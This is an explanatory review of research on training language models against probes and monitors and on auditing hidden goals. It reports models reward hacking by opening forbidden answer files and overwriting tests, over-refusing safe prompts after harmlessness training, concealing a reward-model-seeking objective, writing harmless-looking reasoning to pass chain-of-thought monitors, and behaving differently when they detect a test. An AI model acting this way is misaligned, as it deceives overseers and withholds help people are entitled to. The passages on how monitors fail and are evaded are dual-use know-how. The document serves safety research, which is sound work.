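where s is how far the attempt's highest reading for rule-breaking lies above the average of 32 attempts at the same problem, in standard deviations. An attempt that earned 1 by peeking and had s = 1.5 would receive only 0.4. (The factor 0.4 shrinks when all 32 attempts earn similar rewards.) Peeking nearly vanished within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. A random direction changed nothing. Discarding every attempt that peeked worked in only one of three runs.

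The honest solutions are a little less impressive than they look, because the target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt. A model could earn full reward without the file by learning this pattern, so the shaped models may have learned a permitted shortcut in place of the forbidden one.

The pattern did not help in the next test, which used chess puzzles the models had never trained on and again included a forbidden file containing the solution. Before training, the model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The shaped models opened it in at most 0.4% and solved 48% to 71% honestly. The 71% result came from training in which a separate frozen model supplied the score.

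So the training changed more than a habit specific to Countdown, but it's hard to say how much more, because the two tasks have the same layout. A model that had only learned to leave forbidden answer files closed would do as well as one that respects its instructions generally. Fel and colleagues didn't test a different kind of rule, such as an instruction not to contact a customer, on which the two models would behave differently.

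### Harmlessness that became refusal

The third experiment used only the internal score as the reward. The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusal direction removed. Using a frozen copy of each original model, they computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and safe answers, then rewarded low readings along that direction. Every training prompt was a harmful request. A second term in the training objective kept each model's output close to a teacher model's.

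The table gives the results for Mistral. A judging model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, both for ordinary responses and for responses forced to open with words of compliance. The safe prompts sound alarming but are harmless.

| Training | Harmfulness | After a compliant opening | Safe prompts answered | New safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% |
| Preference pairs chosen by a judging model | 0.25 | 0.55 | 92% | 91% |
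| Imitating the least harmful of several answers | 0.27 | 0.74 | 94% | 86% |
| Lowering a probe's reading through the activations | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% |
| Internal reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% |

Llama's harmfulness also fell to 0.01. These figures come from a single run per setting.

The column for compliant openings is relevant to the complaint that refusal training affects only the first few tokens. Mistral was still fairly easy to steer into harmful responses with a compliant opening after training with the judge-based methods, but not after training with the internal reward. One reason is that the internal reward scored tokens throughout the response. It worked best when it penalized each token only for harm in the next ten tokens or so. With a horizon of about 100 tokens, harmfulness after a compliant opening rose to between 0.33 and 0.47, because the penalty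 spread over the whole opening, including the words the model had been forced to use.

The improvement came with more refusals. The two models now refused 14% to 20% of the safe prompts, and Mistral left a third unanswered in a separate set of safe prompts not used to choose the final version. The researchers had chosen the least harmful version that still answered at least 80% of the first set, so Mistral's 80% is the minimum they allowed. A developer could set a higher minimum and accept more harmful answers. The older probe method had a harmfulness of 0.16 but answered as many safe prompts as the original model.

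Longer training made the problem much worse. Harmfulness was still 0.01, but Mistral answered only 40% of the safe prompts after 400 updates, and Llama answered only 58% after 1,000. The models responded to harmful requests with long moralising or strings of refusal phrases that continued until the length limit. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral replied that it was not a lawyer and that it strongly condemned illegal activities.

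Here, training on the model's internal representations still produced refusal, and in a cruder form than ordinary refusal training usually does. A refusal contains no harmful content, so it scores well on any request, as silence would have. The training included only harmful requests, so no reward depended on recognising a harmless one. The reading of the activations was accurate enough, but it was used only to enforce the rule that responses shouldn't contain harm.

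That rule doesn't distinguish between the two models that declined to help defraud the pensioner. It would also discourage both from writing the bank's sample scam call. To favour the model that gives weight to victims, training would need pairs of requests that differ only in whether anyone gets hurt, with a reward for helping when nobody does. A reliance rule might come closer, since it could penalise decisions that depend on how a request sounds, but the harmfulness experiment used only an expression rule.

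### Comparison with output monitors and filtered data

Instead of a probe, training can use a second language model, or judge, that reads the finished response and penalises bad behaviour. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings where it learns, without encouragement, to cheat by overwriting the tests for its code, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or filling a biography with invented details. The probe read the activations of the model being trained, and the judge was about sixty times the size of that model.

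Neither monitor worked well when the researchers simply penalized the model whenever it fired. In the coding task, most of the ten runs with each monitor still ended in reward hacking, and the models learned to evade both. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked. An artificial monitor that was right only 70% of the time, with its errors assigned at random, did at least as well as the real ones. A real monitor tends to miss the same kind of case every time, which gives the model a pattern to exploit that random errors lack.

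The researchers then made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and discarded responses the probe flagged instead of penalising them. In the medical task, agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by 22.4 points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the judge reduced hallucination by 86.2 points and the probe by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat.

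This result is less favourable than the one from Countdown, and differences between the tasks may explain why. The forbidden behaviour in Countdown was opening a file, which is a single recognisable action, whereas invented details can take any form. Countdown also gave the model an easy, honest way to earn full reward, and Wong and colleagues found that this matters. Without a monitor, all of their runs on hard coding problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. A probe may need to do much less when the model can easily earn full reward honestly.

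Filtering the training data works best when individual examples reveal the problem, and activations can help to find those examples. Anthropic used persona vectors to rank real conversations by how far each would push a model towards a trait, and models trained on the top-ranked ones acquired more of it. A judging model had rated some of these conversations as harmless. Requests for romantic role-play, for example, activated the sycophancy vector, and confident answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. The same approach failed for Olmo 3, where the sycophancy probe's readings on the preference data were similar to those of a random direction.

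The case for internal signals depends on the trait. If the trait shows up as a visible act in a finished response, a capable judge model may do as well or better, though this requires running a large model on every response. But a judge can't detect a slight bias spread across a whole dataset, because no single response shows it clearly. A value such as concern for victims could fall into either group, depending on whether the training data contain choices where that concern makes a difference.

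### Whether one trait brings another with it

Making a model less eager to please might indirectly make it more likely to refuse harmful requests, even ones its safety data never covered. Wang, Zou and Wu tested this on 296 harmful requests, using the models they had trained while adding the sycophancy feature.

How often the models refused these requests was hardly related to how sycophantic they were. In the largest model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points and refusals rose by 1.7. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1. The versions that had become more sycophantic refused about as often as before. Random features sometimes raised refusals as much as the sycophancy feature did. Arora, Schluter and colleagues had found that training and prompting a model for honesty or empathy made it refuse more, so some traits do affect refusal, but sycophancy apparently does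 not.

The result was different when the researchers added user pressure to each request, in a line that praised the model, expressed trust in it or threatened disappointment, and urged it to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers reduced refusals of these requests by 7.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model. Adding the sycophancy feature during training recovered more than half of this loss in the middle-sized model and about 95% in the largest. In the smallest, refusals rose above their original level.

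This makes sense if sycophancy affects a decision only when pleasing the user is one of the model's considerations. Sycophancy gives a model little reason to help a man who simply asks for a phone script to defraud a pensioner, but more reason if he adds that a good assistant would trust him. Reducing sycophancy removes that added reason but doesn't make the model care about the pensioner, so a model that would have written the script for a blunt request still writes it.

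The recovery needs confirmation, because the researchers chose which versions to test for it and revised the training recipe for some of them along the way. The added line also combined flattery with a plain instruction to comply, so part of the effect may come from resistance to instructions rather than to flattery.

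## Whether the value changes or only stops being visible

A probe's reading can fall during training because the model has lost a trait, or because it has kept the trait in a form the probe doesn't detect. A penalty based on the reading doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe finds indifference to victims in its activations, and by the end of training the probe finds none. The model may now give weight to victims' losses, or it may be as indifferent as before, in which case the developer can no longer use the probe to detect the indifference.

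### The most forbidden technique

Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should never train on what interpretability tools find. In his notation, an AI produces an output X by some method M, and researchers study M with a technique T. Developers may train on X but never on M or T, "because [T] is how you figure out when the model is misbehaving". Training on T teaches the model to defeat T, so developers can no longer see how the model works where they most need to.

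Mowshowitz was writing about an OpenAI study of chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A monitor checked this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, and its verdict became part of the reward. At first this produced a more capable model that hacked no more than before. With further training, the model kept hacking but wrote harmless-looking reasoning, which the monitor passed. His explanation is that the model learns not to hack first because that is the easier way to avoid the penalty. Fooling the monitor is harder to learn but earns more reward, so with enough training the model learns to do that instead.

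The argument is older than that study. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. But the evidence in Mowshowitz's post is about written reasoning, which a model can change by choosing other words. It doesn't show how easily training can alter a pattern of activations that later layers need.

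Mowshowitz would also restrict much weaker uses of a detector. If developers close only the loopholes their monitor reveals, they may push the model towards those the monitor misses. OpenAI also raised this possibility, though it had found no evidence of it. On a strict reading, even choosing between two finished models by their probe results applies some of the pressure Mowshowitz would forbid.

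Developers find it hard to follow such a rule. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed the chains of thought of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the training signal, and one error went unnoticed for a long time. Training on outputs alone isn't fully safe either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model trained to give safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, and training then reinforces both.

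### Replies to the objection

Most defenders of training on internal signals accept that the risk is real but deny that it is unique to internals, because all training rewards some imperfect proxy for what developers want. Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, point out that ordinary methods reward responses that look aligned, which a capable model could produce by faking compliance. They suggest that faking may be harder when the training signal comes from the model's activations. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours more use of imperfect proxies in training, but concedes that they also partly train for hidden misbehaviour.

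A second reply is that the result depends on how much a model gains from keeping the trait. Training tends to find the easiest way to raise the score. If honest behavior earns almost as much reward as cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving honestly and would gain little from hiding the trait. When cheating is the only way to score well, the penalty has to hold up against every way of evading it that training finds. This may be why probes worked better in the Countdown game than on Wong and colleagues' hard coding problems.

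Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a much narrower proposal in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He thinks Mowshowitz is right about language models but points to compassion as a case where something similar works. A person can feel bad just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to the contents of beliefs. In Byrnes's account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes what the person wants but doesn't directly change the belief that triggered it, so it creates no direct pressure for the belief to become unreadable.

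Byrnes later corrected himself, noting that if a person already has a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the alarm and happens to try it, the reward will still make them use it more often. A language model has no obvious division between beliefs and desires. The closest substitute is probably the frozen copy that Goodfire used to compute rewards. It has the same weakness, because training can favour any text that the frozen copy misreads.

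### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues tested the objection directly by using probes as the only signal for better behaviour. At each step, the model writes responses and a probe gives every token a reading z, which is positive if the token looks harmful. The cost of a token is

max(0, 1 + z),

so a reading of 0.5 costs 1.5, and a reading of −1 or lower costs nothing. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions. The weight updates pass through the probe, so training can lower the cost by changing the activations directly as well as by changing the text.

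For harmful requests, the researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a Llama model with its refusal direction removed. When they kept the probe frozen, the models' activations soon moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Mowshowitz predicts this outcome. It also fits a narrower warning he quotes from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, that training against a static monitor will probably produce a model whose reward hacking the monitor can't detect.

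The result changed when the researchers kept training the probe. After every update of the model, they trained it a little further on the model's current activations for the same 1,500 labelled responses, half of them harmful. Shifting the activations now evaded the probe only briefly, because the probe's further training adjusted it to the shift. Harmful answers became much less common, and the models kept most of their general ability. In a separate experiment, the same procedure made the reasoning model Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it otherwise states. In both experiments, a probe trained from scratch on the finished model worked about as well as one trained on the original. Libon and colleagues take this as evidence against a categorical ban.

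It's less clear what the models learned to value. They rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Similarly, the man who wants to defraud the pensioner might get a script for a friendly call to his grandmother. That protects the pensioner, but a model that gave weight to her loss would have no reason to misunderstand the request. The model would also need to understand such requests to help the bank train its staff.

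Other factors matter besides updating the probe. Libon and colleagues cite two earlier projects that used probe scores to discourage deception, one by Cundy and Gleave (2025) and one by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026). They summarise these projects as showing that whether such training improves behaviour or only evades the detector depends on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* examines how its lie detector scored different responses to one question. The detector responded mostly to whether an answer was true, but partly to features that only tend to accompany lies, which training can remove while the model still lies.

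### What a detector can still see

"The probe stopped working" can describe several different situations, all of which Fel and colleagues call circumvention. They avoid the more common word "obfuscation" because it suggests an intention to conceal, whereas the training algorithm only makes whatever changes still reduce the loss. To tell the situations apart, they define five levels of monitoring, each of which changes more of the original detector than the one before.

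| Level | Detector | What it shows if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The concept is still readable in the old way |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is readable along some direction |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still contains the information |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The model represents the concept elsewhere |
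| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The text shows the concept, whatever the trained model represents |

A developer who relies on one fixed probe needs level 1 to hold. Someone with labelled examples and access to the finished model needs only level 2 or 3. Level 5 doesn't depend on the trained model's activations, so it is always available but can't show why that model acted.

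Fel and colleagues found three things that can happen to a penalised concept in the experiment on land birds and water birds. One is that the concept moves to a different direction. When the penalty stayed on the original background direction, the network stopped relying on that direction but began to encode the background along another. A new linear probe can find the new direction, and the penalty can be updated to target it. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy in the worst group of pictures from about 85% to 95%.

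The concept could also disappear from the layer, as it did at the network's last layer under the Gradient × Input penalty. That penalty also rewards a network for no longer representing the background. When the direction was updated regularly, the activations for land and water backgrounds merged, and even a new nonlinear probe could not tell them apart. This is a good result for a picture's background, but a model that could no longer represent harm to a victim would be unable to protect anyone from it.

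In the third case, the concept persisted in a nonlinear form. For example, suppose a layer outputs only two numbers. They are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the concept is present and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent, with both options equally likely in each case. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. The product of the two numbers still separates them perfectly, because it is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

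Fel and colleagues saw something similar with LEACE, a method that removes a concept from a layer by making the average activations with and without it equal. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the original background detector then scored 0.44 and a new linear one 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear detectors worked again within two layers, so the network had converted the information back to a linear form. The erasure methods made the information nonlinear, but the researchers' own penalties on relying on the concept did not. Under those penalties, the original detector still scored 0.98 or higher at the same layer.

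### Why a useful feature comes back

A linear model small enough to solve by hand explains why deleting a direction often fails. An encoder turns the input into an activation, a fixed operation deletes the direction that carries an unwanted feature u, and a readout w turns the rest into a prediction. As training continues, the part of the encoder that writes u changes at the rate

−(Pw) × average of (δ × u),

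where δ is the prediction minus the correct answer and Pw is the part of the readout that the deletion leaves in place.

Suppose the correct answer is c + 0.5u, where c is what the task is meant to be about and u is an unwanted feature that happens to help. The two are unrelated, with average 0 and variance 1. The activation is (c, u) and the readout has weights (1, 0.5), so the prediction is perfect. Deleting the second number leaves (c, 0). The prediction is now c, and the error δ is −0.5u. The average of δ × u is −0.5 and Pw is (1, 0), so the encoder's weights for u change at the rate

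−(1, 0) × (−0.5) = (0.5, 0).

Training has begun to write u into the first number, from which the readout already reads c. After a step of size 0.1, the first number is c + 0.05u, and the prediction has regained a tenth of what it lost. This continues until the error no longer depends on u. If u had never helped with the task, the average of δ × u would have been zero and u would not have come back.

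As McGrath warned, pirate speech could return in the same way after a developer deletes it. Deleting the new direction does more damage than deleting the old one, because the first number now encodes c as well as u.

Fel and colleagues then repeatedly deleted the unwanted feature from a small nonlinear network that could reach an accuracy of 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it. When they waited at least 20 steps between deletions, the network rebuilt the feature in linear form. A linear probe could explain at least 90% of the feature's variation, but one more deletion cut accuracy to about 0.50 because it also removed part of what the task needed. When they deleted the feature every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation, but accuracy was still 0.80 after another deletion. The network was using the feature as much as before, in a form that a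 nonlinear probe could recover almost perfectly.

The nonlinear form was useful only because a later layer could decode it. In a version with only a linear readout after the deletion, a nonlinear probe could still recover the feature, but the model's accuracy fell to 0.50. A model may therefore still use a concept that a linear probe can't find, if a later layer can decode it.

In the toy network, frequent probe updates produced the form that linear probes can't detect. This gives some reason to worry about probes that researchers keep updating, the kind that worked best for Libon and colleagues. The language models have not shown this form so far. When Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness training, nonlinear probes separated harmful from safe answers only slightly better than new linear ones (by 0.02 to 0.04), and the advantage was similar in a model trained without a penalty for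 harm. Penalizing a probe's reading is also gentler than deleting a direction, so the toy result may not carry over.

### How the original detectors fared

In the language models, the largest difference came from whether weight updates could pass through the probe and so change the activations directly. The table gives results for the forbidden answer file and for harmful answers. The first row shows balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on the two kinds of case. The second shows AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a harmful answer above a safe one. Chance is 0.5 for both.

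| Trait | Original probe before training | Original probe, updates through it | Original probe, no updates through it | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

The first row is an average over three training runs of 150 updates. The harmlessness results come from one run per setting, where the drop took only 50 updates and was about as large whether the probe used in training was frozen or updated. A further test supports the explanation. Fel and colleagues started with a penalty computed on a frozen copy of the model. When they added a second penalty that passed through a probe on the trained model's own activations, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

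In the runs with the forbidden file, the models almost stopped opening it even when updates passed through the probe. Anyone could check this from their actions, so the original probe's failure didn't hide continued cheating. Libon and colleagues, by contrast, saw harmful answers continue with a frozen probe. A degraded detector is therefore poor evidence of whether a behaviour has stopped or continued, and losing the detector matters most for traits that can't be checked from actions.

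Longer training made the damage worse. After 400 updates through the probe, the original detector for Mistral scored 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones. A team still relying on it would have got confident but wrong readings. Switching to an old probe at another layer would not have helped much, because the original probes had lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, even though the penalty acted at layer 19. New linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87 across the layers, so a team that trained a new one would have noticed little change.

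A change in the concept's direction isn't a reliable warning sign. Training through the probe rotated Mistral's harmfulness direction by up to 62 degrees. Training on the reward from a frozen copy rotated it by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still scored 0.84. A probe works as long as its boundary separates the two groups, and it can still separate them after a large shift in their averages.

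The effect was milder for sycophancy. The reliance penalty lowered the original detector's AUROC from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe separated the cases perfectly throughout training. A successful penalty should produce these results, but the new probe's success is equally consistent with a failed one. Distinguishing the two would require testing the model's reliance along the new probe's direction.

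### What the experiments leave open

Most of these detection scores come from texts that the trained model didn't write. For the forbidden file, Fel and colleagues ran transcripts from the original model through each trained version. For harmfulness, they used a fixed set of labelled answers. They needed texts from elsewhere because the trained models had almost stopped producing the behaviour. But rule-breaking can be detectable in a model's activations when it processes such texts, while its own rare lapses look different. A score of 0.97 on the original model's transcripts therefore doesn't measure how many of those lapses a new probe would catch.

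The models were also small, the largest in the harmfulness, honesty and forbidden-file experiments having 14 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues call it an open question whether their mostly favourable results hold for frontier models and full-scale training runs. The length of training may matter as much as size. In the toy network, the nonlinear form grew more slowly than the linear one and took over later, so a run of 50 or 150 updates could end before anything similar appeared. Using a frozen copy protects only the copy, not the model in training. Mistral's original probes had lost accuracy in its last layers after a long run with such a reward, the same kind of run that had produced the endless moralising refusals.

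Fel and colleagues acknowledge that indirect pressure can also erode monitoring, even if no update ever passes through a probe. This pressure arises when developers adjust rewards or settings whenever a monitor finds a problem. Laboratories make such adjustments constantly, and an experiment with a single training run can't show their combined effect over many generations of a model.

Everything above also describes a training algorithm that follows the loss, without any planning by the model. Fel and colleagues point to earlier work on models that might deliberately suppress a representation and relearn it later, or influence the tools and the people who read them. Their experiments don't cover a model that reasons about how researchers measure it. Such a model could behave well whenever it expected a probe, and its activations on other people's texts wouldn't reveal this.

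## Checking a model's values from the inside

Unlike researchers who train a model against a probe, an auditor who receives someone else's finished model doesn't know which trait to look for, and has to work out what goals the model has beyond those its developers intended. Asking the model won't settle this, because models predict their own behaviour poorly. To measure how well auditors do, researchers deliberately train models to have a known flaw or goal. They give these models, called model organisms, to people or AI agents who don't know what the flaw or goal is.

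### A hidden goal and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model concealed its objective, which was to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, the network that predicts human preferences in RLHF. Three of the four human teams that investigated found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

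*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired the goal. The model first trained on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a preference against answers that send people to a doctor. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

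The other five biases appeared only in the documents. We wouldn't expect a model that had only picked up 47 habits to show them, so they help distinguish a goal from a collection of habits. The auditor has to make the same distinction without the list of biases. Adding chocolate to an omelette looks like a quirk, and only the model's belief about what graders reward connects it to leaving out advice to see a doctor.

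Sparse autoencoders helped less than hoped with this kind of audit. Bricken and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents in place of people. Their agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. In their own rerun, an autoencoder trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help the agent, whatever other tools the agent had.

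Searching the training data worked very well. Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could also search the later training data. The agents with access to both assumed that a bad goal would come from post-training and mostly looked there, while those with only the pretraining text searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. A real audit would rarely be this easy. If a model came to seek its grader's approval during ordinary reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's o3 checkpoints seem to have done, no document in its training data would describe the goal.

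### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench tests many planted behaviours with many tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Flattery appears in most conversations, but other behaviours need a cue, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour through either chat transcripts that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. One method only showed them answers that didn't confess, and a stricter one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Training a model for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and training against confession produced 56 models.

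The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them matched. The table gives its success rate over all 56 models. The "helper" is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with helper | 58.0% |
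| Making the model write the user's messages, with helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's reply, with helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last row involves the model's internals. The researchers tested five internal tools, and how much they helped depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering lowered that average, and the other four averaged about 51%. But on models trained on transcripts the internal tools made almost no difference, and after the stricter training they made the agent slightly worse.

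Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. A confession produced by steering is therefore weak evidence of a bad motive. The most useful internal tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and a direction computed from replies that open with a confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In the models that were easiest to audit, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder and 15 with the best external tools.

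The auditing agent caused some of the failures. In a model that faked solutions by hard-coding test answers, the autoencoder showed features for programming-contest formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might learn more from the same output. On the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts and then with the stricter method, success averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

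A correct guess in AuditBench also only has to name a behaviour, not its cause. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as growing steadily more peppy during a conversation, are hardly values.

### Why planted goals may be too easy to find

Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that ordinary training may not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activation at each of the first five tokens. The traces appeared even though the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.

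The differences revealed the training topic. The researchers translated them into related words and also used them to steer the models. One model had learned to love cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it with its own difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

They then gave an agent these results for 33 model organisms and let it send each one five prompts. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. Without the results, an agent identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. With the results and no prompts, it was 82%.

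Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. Undoing the change along that direction made the models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text. When they mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic, but some models also learned the intended facts less well. General chat training left little or no trace.

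This may explain why the document-trained models in AuditBench were the easiest to audit. Half of the transcript data was ordinary conversation, which would weaken such a trace, although the two kinds of training also differ in other ways. A value that a model picks up during normal post-training, along with thousands of other lessons, would probably leave no common topic to detect. Success rates on model organisms therefore probably overstate how well the same tools would work on a commercial model. They are more relevant to models that companies fine-tune for a single field, where Minder and colleagues still found partial traces.

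### Putting activations into words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other estimates the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the original activation.

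If the second copy rebuilds (2.5, 0.4, 1) as (2.3, 0.4, 0.8), the error is 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average error is also 0.08, and activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.4 from their mean, the descriptions capture 1 − 0.08 / 0.4 = 80% of the variation. The real tools captured between 60% and 80%.

This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, because some runs without that step produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstruction. The finished tools' descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. But the researchers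 could only check claims about the text, and they had no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

When the researchers repeated the hidden-objective audit, agents with this tool could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions and found one that identified this as a known reward-model bias. But the researchers had trained the tool at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and descriptions from versions trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. A report also counted as a success if it showed that the model represented its habits as documented biases, which in Fel and colleagues' terms is evidence of expression but not yet of reliance.

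Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reliance in a smaller case. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the odd-number request that Højmark and colleagues used as an example, with a clue that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed the reward for even numbers to a penalty in the tool's descriptions, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference at a single token. It then gave odd numbers much more often, so its representation of the reward seems to have been part of the reason it chose even numbers.

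Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it ever says them. They measure how a small change to an activation would alter the network's final layer at the current token and all later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts. The averaging filters out how a concept happens to be used in one particular text. The result is a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Suppose "victim" has the direction (2, 0, 0.5) and "invoice" has (0, 1, 1). Leaving out a normalising step, the toy activation (2.5, 0.4, 1) scores

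2 × 2.5 + 0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

for "victim" and 0 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for "invoice", so "victim" ranks higher. The method, called the Jacobian lens, works mainly for concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

In safety tests, the lens showed words like "leverage" and "panic" that weren't explicit in the models' replies. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code.

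Gurnee and colleagues also used the method to change behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train the ethical behaviour itself. The model then behaved measurably better in the same situations when nobody interrupted. After training, words like "honest" and "integrity" ranked high in its activations, and removing those representations largely reversed the improvement. This is unusually direct evidence of an internal cause, since the training created a representation and the better behaviour depended on it. It is less clear whether that cause is a value. The training prepares the model to be asked about its conduct, so the model may have learned to act well where it could be questioned. A billing model trained this way might report the overcharges for much the same reason as a model that reports them because it predicts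 that a grader will check.

### What developers check before release

Developers publish a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's cards have included checks of the model's internals since at least 2025, when the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* had sections on detecting and inhibiting the model's awareness of being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good values if it depends on the model recognising the test.

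To suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, Anthropic compares a prompt that says it is being tested with a matched prompt that doesn't, then steers against the resulting direction during the safety tests. Neel Nanda cited this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

Inhibiting test awareness in Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, modestly increased some bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. The other possibility it gives is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would be just as careful with real requests.

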